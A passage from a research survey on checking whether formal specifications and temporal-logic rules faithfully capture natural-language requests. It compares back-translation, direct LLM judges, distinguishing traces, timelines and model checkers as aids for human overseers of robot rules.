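| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with hints | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The direct judge is a single model given the request and the artifact together. claimcheck scored 8.2 to 9.8 points higher. Part of that gap came from the instructions in claimcheck's prompts, which list harmless rewrites and common kinds of mismatch. When the direct judge received the same list, the gap shrank to between 4.2 and 6.0 points.

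Most of the remaining gain came from accepting more of the faithful artifacts. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88.4% of the faulty statements, while the direct judge with hints rejected 95.9%. Claimcheck's rejection rate was also slightly lower on Isabelle and Rocq, and higher only on Dafny. Anyone more worried about approving a bad rule than about wasting time on a good one might prefer the direct judge in three of the four languages.

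The case for hiding the request from the describing model is stronger. When the model could see it, the overall score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points, and the share of faulty artifacts that the tool rejected fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. The descriptions apparently shifted towards what the request asked for, much as Tumova and colleagues' English version of the epoxy rule matched what they intended rather than their formula.

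How much the description helps depends on the judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest judge in the study, scored between 91.4 and 94.8 without a description. A description added 0.6 to 3.9 points, bringing it within a point of its score with hints alone. A weaker judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, gained as much as 27.5 points. In these runs the judge also saw the artifact, which had lowered claimcheck's score by 1.4 to 4.5 points in the main test, so the full two-step method might still help a strong judge a little. The description may matter less for automatic checking as models improve, but a person who can't read the formula will still need it.

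### A round trip that lost to direct judging

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Mathesis*, made a similar comparison and got the opposite result. They used Lean statements that language models had written for problems from China's university entrance exam, and people labelled each statement as right or wrong. Both methods used DeepSeek-V3 for every step. Judging the statements directly gave an F1 score of 0.85, while translating them back into ordinary language and comparing the results with the original problems gave 0.65.

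F1 combines precision, the share of approved statements that were right, with recall, the share of right statements that the method approved.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 73% | 100% | 0.85 |
| Round trip | 93% | 50% | 0.65 |
| LeanScorer | 94% | 89% | 0.92 |

The direct judge approved every right statement, but more than a quarter of its approvals were wrong. If 73% of the statements in the sample were right, a judge that approved everything would have had the same precision and recall. The round trip turned away half of the right statements, but only 7% of its approvals were mistakes. (Yu and colleagues describe its low recall as missed inconsistencies, which suggests the opposite reading of the scores. Elsewhere, however, they use "false positive" for a wrong statement that passes the check.)

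So the conflict with claimcheck comes partly from the scoring. F1 gives no credit for rejecting a wrong statement, but doing so counts for half of Amster and Baker's score. On their score, the precision and recall in the table would put the round trip ahead only if more than about 60% of the statements were right. A method with fewer false approvals may be better for an overseer despite its lower F1.

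The two studies also used different kinds of error. Yu and colleagues' wrong statements contained mistakes that language models had made, such as assuming the conclusion or summing over the wrong range. Amster and Baker generated their faulty statements with fixed rules, and 92% of those in Isabelle and 83% of those in Rocq were negations of the original. A judge can spot a negation much more easily than a shifted boundary. The strength of the judging model does not explain the conflict, since weak judges gained the most from descriptions in Amster and Baker's tests.

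LeanScorer, Yu and colleagues' own method, did best in their comparison. It splits the problem into premises and conclusions and rates how well the Lean statement expresses each one. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) combines this idea with back-translation. Its tool writes an English description of an assertion about Java code, then checks whether every clause of the description has a counterpart in the request, and vice versa. In one example, the request concerns inserting an item at any valid position in a list. The description of one candidate mentions only positions "less than the list size", so the judge flags that it leaves out insertion at the end.

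The same example also shows that comparing texts can miss differences in behaviour. Two other candidates both received a perfect score, although they behave differently when the inserted item is null, Java's marker for "no object". One crashes in that case, but its description says only that the element at the position equals the inserted one. Liu and colleagues found the difference by running automatic tests on the code.

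### The nearest test on temporal formulas

None of claimcheck's cases involves a formula about a run over time. Amster and Baker note that they are all single contracts or theorem statements, short enough to take in at once. *SCP-NL2TL* comes closer, because it compares back-translation with a direct judge on STL, LTL and SpaTiaL, a logic that adds spatial relations such as "inside" and "overlaps". Each score in the table is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen wrong formula as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

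| Method | STL | LTL | SpaTiaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation, then a judge | 0.634 | 0.693 | 0.871 |
| Direct judge | 0.630 | 0.651 | 0.892 |
| Text similarity | 0.585 | 0.585 | 0.662 |
| Agreement among five translations | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.867 |
| Back-translation and agreement combined | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.920 |

Back-translation made practically no difference for STL, helped somewhat for LTL and did slightly worse for SpaTiaL. Combining it with repeated translation worked better than either method alone, because the two catch different errors. When all five translations of an STL request agreed, they were still wrong 37.5% of the time, and back-translation could identify some of those errors.

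The detailed LTL results are less encouraging for temporal wording. Back-translation scored 0.803 and the direct judge 0.701 on formulas with four or more atomic propositions, but only 0.558 and 0.588 on formulas with one or two. In these short formulas, 52.9% of the errors were confused operators and 41.9% were mistakes of scope or nesting. The check was therefore close to chance on the kinds of errors that "until" and "always A or B" tend to cause.

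The scores also have limited practical use so far. If an engineer limits accepted wrong formulas to 10% of all STL requests, the system accepts 34.7% of requests using the combined score and withholds the rest. Because the limit applies to all requests and not just the accepted ones, up to about 29% of the accepted formulas could be wrong.

Faults in the benchmark somewhat lower the scores of all the methods. In 114 cases, the same instruction appears with conflicting reference formulas. One instruction in the paper's examples reads "On condition that (prop_1), then (prop_2)", and adds that "this scenario" must always hold for the first 3 to 12 time units. The translator applied this time window to the whole if-then statement, which is a natural reading, but the reference applies it only to prop_2, starting from each moment when prop_1 holds. The program that labels formulas as right or wrong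 allows only for reordered parts and a few standard rewrites, so it may mark some equivalent temporal formulas as errors.

### A test that would settle it

Both claimcheck and *SCP-NL2TL* test whether a formula matches a request. A test of fidelity should instead compare the English with the formula, and a solver makes this possible without any request. Researchers could take LTL and STL formulas from real requirements and make several versions of each. A solver would prove some versions equivalent to the original, and the others would each differ from it in one temporal detail: F instead of G, U instead of W, a missing "always", a moved bracket, or a window that starts from the wrong moment. Each translation method would then translate every version into English.

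For any two versions that are not equivalent, the solver can produce a trace that one allows and the other forbids. People who have seen only the English sentence would decide whether the trace obeys it, and the researchers would check their answers against the formula. The traces should include edge cases, such as a run in which the alarm never sounds, a delivery exactly on the deadline, or a robot that keeps waiting after the door has opened. Booth and colleagues' participants usually applied an English rule correctly to a single situation, so if most readers got a trace wrong, that would suggest a fault in the sentence. If readers were evenly split, the sentence would probably be ambiguous.

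Researchers could use the same formulas to settle the dispute between claimcheck and *Mathesis* for temporal logic. One judge would see the request and the formula, and another would see the request and a description of the formula written by a model that never saw the request. Both judges should use the strongest model available and receive the same hints, and the researchers should report missed errors and false alarms separately. Amster and Baker's 1,296 Lean cases gave a margin of error of about two points, so a similar number of cases for each logic would be enough to detect gains as large as theirs.

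## Whether overseers must recognise a request or foresee every behaviour

A faithful translation can be easy or hard to judge, depending on what the reader has to decide. Someone who asked for a blind to stay closed for five minutes can easily recognise that "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds" isn't what they asked for. Someone deciding whether a robot will behave acceptably under a set of rules has to predict its behaviour in every run those rules allow. The most encouraging results with human readers come from recognition tasks, and the most discouraging from prediction tasks.

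### Six paths past a guard

Suppose a robot starts in the bottom-left corner of a 3 by 3 grid and moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. It must not meet the guard who stands in the centre. The robot's rule is F[0,4] far_corner, which translates to "The robot reaches the opposite corner within four moves."

The sentence is faithful and anyone can understand it. The robot has no moves to spare, so it must go right twice and up twice, in some order. That leaves six paths:

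| Path | Position after two moves | Meets the guard |
|---|---|---|
| right, right, up, up | bottom-right corner | no |
| up, up, right, right | top-left corner | no |
| right, up, right, up | centre | yes |
| right, up, up, right | centre | yes |
| up, right, up, right | centre | yes |
| up, right, right, up | centre | yes |

A reader who knows about the guard will probably picture the robot going round the edge. That path obeys the rule and is safe, so the reader may approve the rule even though four of the six paths it permits meet the guard. Siu and colleagues suspect their participants did the same, and call this satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on the first option that is good enough.

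Finding a few more safe paths doesn't help much. On a 5 by 5 grid with eight moves allowed, there are 70 paths: 36 go through the centre and 34 avoid it. A reader could easily draw three safe paths, and Hurley and colleagues required only three before a participant could answer "valid".

One participant had a better method of imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. If it couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could still miss the deadline. This replaces "Are all the runs acceptable?" with "Can I find a bad one?" The questions are logically equivalent, but a reader asking the second can't stop after finding one safe path.

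### Why the two sets of results can both be right

Ye and Yin tested recognition by having participants compare a sentence with a request they had written themselves. Participants could accept the sentence without imagining any run of the system. Siu and colleagues, and later Hurley and colleagues, tested prediction, using rules that participants had not written. High acceptance in the first study is therefore compatible with low accuracy in the other two, and would be even if the same people had taken part in all three.

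Hurley and colleagues cite Sanneman and Shah's scheme, which divides what users need to know about a system into perceiving what it does, comprehending it, and predicting what it will do. They argue that validation requires prediction, because people have to foresee all the consequences of a rule.

Whether recognising a request is enough depends on where the rule came from. If a language model translated a user's request into a formal rule, the user can catch the model's mistakes by checking whether the plain-language explanation matches what they asked for. But if a program learned the rule from recorded runs, the overseer has no request to recognise. Nor does a safety officer who has to approve rules that another department wrote.

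Recognition also fails when the request is incomplete. Suppose the user of the grid robot asks for it to reach the opposite corner within four moves but doesn't think of the guard. The translation matches the request, so the user accepts it. Ye and Yin's loop doesn't reveal the omission, because the restatement doesn't mention the guard either.

Ye and Yin defend restatement by comparing it to human teamwork, where a good engineer repeats an assignment back to the supervisor before starting. The comparison leaves out that an engineer who knew the building would probably also warn the supervisor about a guard in the middle. A back-translator that must stick to the formula can't add that warning, so it would have to come from somewhere else.

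No study seems to have asked the same people both to recognise their request in a set of rules and to foresee every behaviour those rules allow. Greenman and colleagues come close, since their participants translated formulas into English and judged traces. But translating a formula is different from recognising one's own request, and judging a single trace covers much less than foreseeing everything a rule allows. Hurley and colleagues compared drawing runs with judging whole rules, but did not test recognition.

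### Runs that separate two readings

Several researchers have proposed showing people what a rule allows instead of improving its wording. The best developed method uses distinguishing traces, which are runs that one candidate formula allows and another forbids. The user accepts or rejects each run, as in Roy and Huang's program, and either answer eliminates a candidate.

A distinguishing trace could have helped with the dressing robot that had to stop "upon" losing track of the user. In one such trace, the robot loses track of the user for three steps, stops for the first, and moves during the other two. The rule allows this run with "upon" but not with "whenever". A care worker who didn't know the difference between the two words would probably reject the run immediately.

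Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Requirements Formalization*, built a system called ARTEMIS around this idea. One of their examples is an aircraft requirement to "latch an autopilot pullup" when the aircraft exceeds its sensor limits, provided that the pilot is not in control and nothing has failed. ARTEMIS works as follows:

1. A language model divides the requirement into parts and suggests several FRETISH wordings for each. The part about exceeding the limits gets "upon" and "whenever", and the part about pulling up gets nine candidates.
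2. The user checks that the parts cover the whole requirement and add nothing to it.
3. For each part, the program derives formulas that leave out the details of the other parts. The runs for the pull-up part therefore show only whether the aircraft is pulling up.
4. The program looks for a run that about half the remaining candidates allow. The user accepts or rejects it, and the program discards every candidate that disagrees.
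5. When no run can separate the remaining candidates for any part, the program assembles the full rule.

The fourth step is what saves the user work. Take four possible readings of when the aircraft must pull up:

| Run shown to the user | At the first step | At the second step | At some step | At every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulls up at step 2 only | forbids | allows | allows | forbids |
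| Pulls up at step 3 only | forbids | forbids | allows | forbids |
| Pulls up at step 1 only | allows | forbids | allows | forbids |

The program starts with the run in the top row because it divides the readings evenly. If the user accepts it, the program shows the run in the middle row to separate the two remaining readings. If the user rejects it, the program shows the run in the bottom row instead. Two answers are enough to identify one of four readings, and each further answer can double that number. LTLTalk, an earlier tool, compares candidates in pairs and may need up to n − 1 answers for n candidates.

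Mendoza and colleagues compared the two tools on 218 requirements for ventilators, robots, aircraft and other systems. ARTEMIS never needed more than 11 runs for a requirement, while LTLTalk needed as many as 93. The runs were short, averaging about three steps.

In this experiment, the researchers simulated a user who judged runs by an expert's formula and never made a mistake. Real users will make mistakes, and a single mistake can eliminate the right candidate. If people judged these runs as accurately as Booth and colleagues' participants judged traffic scenes (92.6%), and their mistakes were independent, they would answer three questions in a row correctly 79% of the time, but eleven in a row 43% of the time. A practical version would probably have to repeat some questions or let users change their answers.

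The right formula also has to be among the candidates. "Latch" might mean that the aircraft starts pulling up at the second step and continues for ever, which is not one of the four readings in the table. A user who meant that would reject the run in the top row and then the one in the bottom row, leaving only "at every step". The program would stop with that rule, which also requires a pull-up at the first step.

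Mendoza and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison by adding experts' formulas to the candidates. Without those formulas, their language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, produced no acceptable formula for 14% of the requirements, even when allowed 1,000 attempts. Newer models would probably fail on fewer requirements.

Distinguishing traces can reveal a forgotten guard only if some candidate mentions the guard. Otherwise all the candidates treat the centre like any other cell, so the program won't choose a trace to test for the guard. It may even infer the wrong rule from the user's answer. Suppose the user would allow six moves, and the program shows a six-move path through the centre to test whether the limit is four or six. The user rejects the path because of the guard, and the program infers that the limit is four.

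### Pictures of everything a formula allows

Li, Gurushankar and colleagues argue in *What's in a Name?* that sets of good and bad examples are not enough for understanding a formula. Their tool, ltl2timeline, draws a single timeline picture of all the runs that satisfy a formula. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend it for checking formulas written by language models.

The tool converts the formula into an automaton, then converts the automaton into an expression that describes sequences of steps. It simplifies the expression with fixed rules and draws the result. Each node is one step and contains a condition that must hold at that step. An egg-shaped node can repeat any number of times, including zero, and a grey box repeats for ever. Parallel lines show alternatives.

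In one example, an engineer wants p to switch between true and false at every step, and considers two formulas:

- G((p ∧ X ¬p) ∨ (¬p ∧ X p))
- G((p ∧ X ¬p) ∧ (¬p ∧ X p))

The two formulas differ in one symbol. For the first, the tool draws two lines that alternate between p and ¬p forever, one starting with p and the other with ¬p. The second formula requires p to be both true and false at the same step, so no run satisfies it, and the tool draws only the word "start". A reader doesn't need to know much logic to see from this drawing that something is wrong.

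Li, Gurushankar and colleagues prove that the pictures represent exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. They tried the tool on 91 formulas from NASA's air-traffic work and a collection of published examples, and it produced manageable pictures for 85. They call this conclusive evidence that the pictures are helpful, but they measured only the pictures' size and complexity, and they leave a survey of engineers to future work.

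In *Understanding Time in Space*, Sloan and Rozier showed several styles of timeline to a focus group of about eight people from one research field. The participants regularly worked with both timelines and automata, but timelines that looked like automata confused them. In an automaton, an arrow shows a possible change of state, whereas in a timeline it only means that time passes. Sloan and Rozier did not measure whether anyone read the timelines correctly, and they plan larger studies with numerical measures.

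*ViSpec* (2015) describes a graphical tool for writing requirements with time limits, and a usability study of whether experts and non-experts could use it to define requirements accurately. Writing a rule is a different skill from judging one that somebody else has written.

Even with a perfectly readable timeline, readers would have to predict the system's behaviour themselves. Without its deadline, the grid rule becomes a node for "not at the far corner", which may repeat, then a node for "at the far corner", then a box in which anything can happen. The first node covers every path through the guard, but the reader still has to realise that "not at the far corner" includes the centre.

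### Edge cases and choices between rules

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show overseers edge cases, which are runs that satisfy the rule but aren't what people wanted. A program can't search for these directly, because it has no specification of what people wanted. They propose that it instead use STL's robustness measure to find a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the rule. In one such run, the delivery robot might deliver a parcel after 119 of the permitted 120 seconds.

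This could work well for checking limits that the rule already contains. An overseer who saw a parcel arrive at the last moment might decide that two minutes is too long. But a run can be dangerous without being close to breaking the rule. If the grid rule requires the robot to come within half a cell of the far corner, all six paths end at the corner, so they all have the same robustness, 0.5. Robustness then doesn't favour a path that meets the guard, and only the requirement for variety could lead the program to show one.

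Showing random runs is simpler, and for common problems it may be enough. On the 5 by 5 grid, three random paths would include at least one through the centre about 89% of the time. But if the guard stood in the bottom-right corner, only one of the 70 paths would meet the guard, and three random paths would include that path about 4% of the time.

Roy and Huang used random runs to test formulas that their program had learned for simulated settings, including a taxi and an office. Of 135 wrong formulas, random runs exposed only 3 within 60 attempts and 21 within 300. The wrong formulas that went undetected misclassified at most 0.2% of runs. No overseer would review enough random examples to find such errors.

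Siu and colleagues propose letting people choose between several rules instead of approving or rejecting one, which might avoid the bias towards "valid". An overseer of the grid robot could choose between "reach the opposite corner within four moves" and "reach the opposite corner within four moves without entering the centre". Comparing the two draws attention to the centre. However, somebody has to think of the alternative first, and the overseer would need a "none of these" option in case all the rules are bad. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing example runs next to a rule. Hurley and colleagues' experiment didn't test that, because their participants had to invent the runs themselves.

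Nobody has yet tested people on edge cases or on choices between rules. Hurley and colleagues also ask whether people who look for loopholes professionally, such as lawyers and forensic accountants, would do better than specialists in formal methods. Testing this would be fairly easy because it needs no new software.

### Leaving the search to a model checker

A program can make the prediction if somebody writes down what must not happen. For the grid robot, an engineer writes the requirement "the robot is never in the guard's cell". A model checker then looks for a path that obeys the four-move rule but breaks the requirement, and finds "right, up, right, up". If the engineer adds the requirement to the rule, only the two paths round the edge remain, and the checker can prove that both are safe. It can do the same on grids with too many paths for anyone to list.

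This removes the part of the job that people did worst in the experiments, but only for aims that somebody can write as a formula. Hurley and colleagues give "watch out for nearby cyclists" as an example of one that is harder to write down.

The overseer still has to decide what the terms mean. If "meeting" the guard means entering the same cell, two paths are safe. If it also means entering a neighbouring cell, no path is safe, because even the paths round the edge pass beside the centre. The checker can work with either definition but can't determine which one the guard would prefer. The overseer must also decide whether the model is realistic, because a proof that assumes a stationary guard is of little use if the guard walks about.

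The hardest remaining job is deciding whether the list of unacceptable events is complete. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who holds that virtually all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than mistakes in implementing them. If so, a checker that finds every violation of an incomplete list will miss most of what causes accidents.

Still, thinking of things that could go wrong is probably easier than imagining every path a robot might take. A nurse doesn't need to work out how the robot might block a fire door to say that it must never do so. The checker can then search for a run in which it does, and seeing one may remind the nurse of something else to add. Combining the nurse's rules with the checker's search seems more promising than asking people to predict behaviour unaided, though no user study has tested it either.

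Sloan and Rozier are working on a related display for spacecraft, whose behaviour depends on too many conditions to predict with certainty. They propose simulating a planned schedule under hundreds or thousands of conditions and combining the results in one picture that shows where failures occur. This could help operators find a weak point in the schedule, but somebody must first define what counts as a failure.

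### Giving the same people both tasks

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to ask the same people both to recognise a request and to predict behaviour from the same rules. Participants could learn about a hospital ward with a delivery robot, including a list of events the hospital considers unacceptable, so that every prediction has a right answer. Each participant would then write several requests for the robot in their own words.

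Experts would formalise each request and check the meaning with the participant. The researchers would leave half of the formulas alone and change one temporal detail in each of the others. Ye and Yin's collection of requirements contains 402 pairs that could serve as models, in which the requirement stays the same and two formulas differ in one respect. Participants would see a faithful English version of each formula and answer two questions:

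- Is this what you asked for?
- Could a robot obey this rule and still do something on the hospital's list?

Half the participants would answer the questions in the opposite order, because looking for bad runs may change how a person reads the sentence. Some requests will be incomplete even if the researchers don't remove anything, because people will forget things like the fire door. The right answer to both questions can then be "yes", and these cases would show how often people approve a rule because it matches what they said.

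Other participants would answer the same questions with one of the aids: distinguishing traces, a timeline, edge cases, a choice of rules, or a run that a model checker found. Hurley and colleagues' experiment had 13 to 15 people per group. If scores vary as much as they did there, each group needs about 40 people for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of ten percentage points. The researchers should count approvals of bad rules separately from rejections of good ones, because an aid that merely makes people suspicious would reduce the first and increase the second.

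If people recognise their own requests accurately but predict behaviour badly, Ye and Yin's loop is a good way to correct translations but a poor way to approve rules. If they also miss many of the changed details, the loop's acceptance rates are weak evidence of whether the rules are right. If one of the aids helps people predict behaviour almost as accurately as they recognise requests, overseers could judge rules they never asked for, including learned ones.
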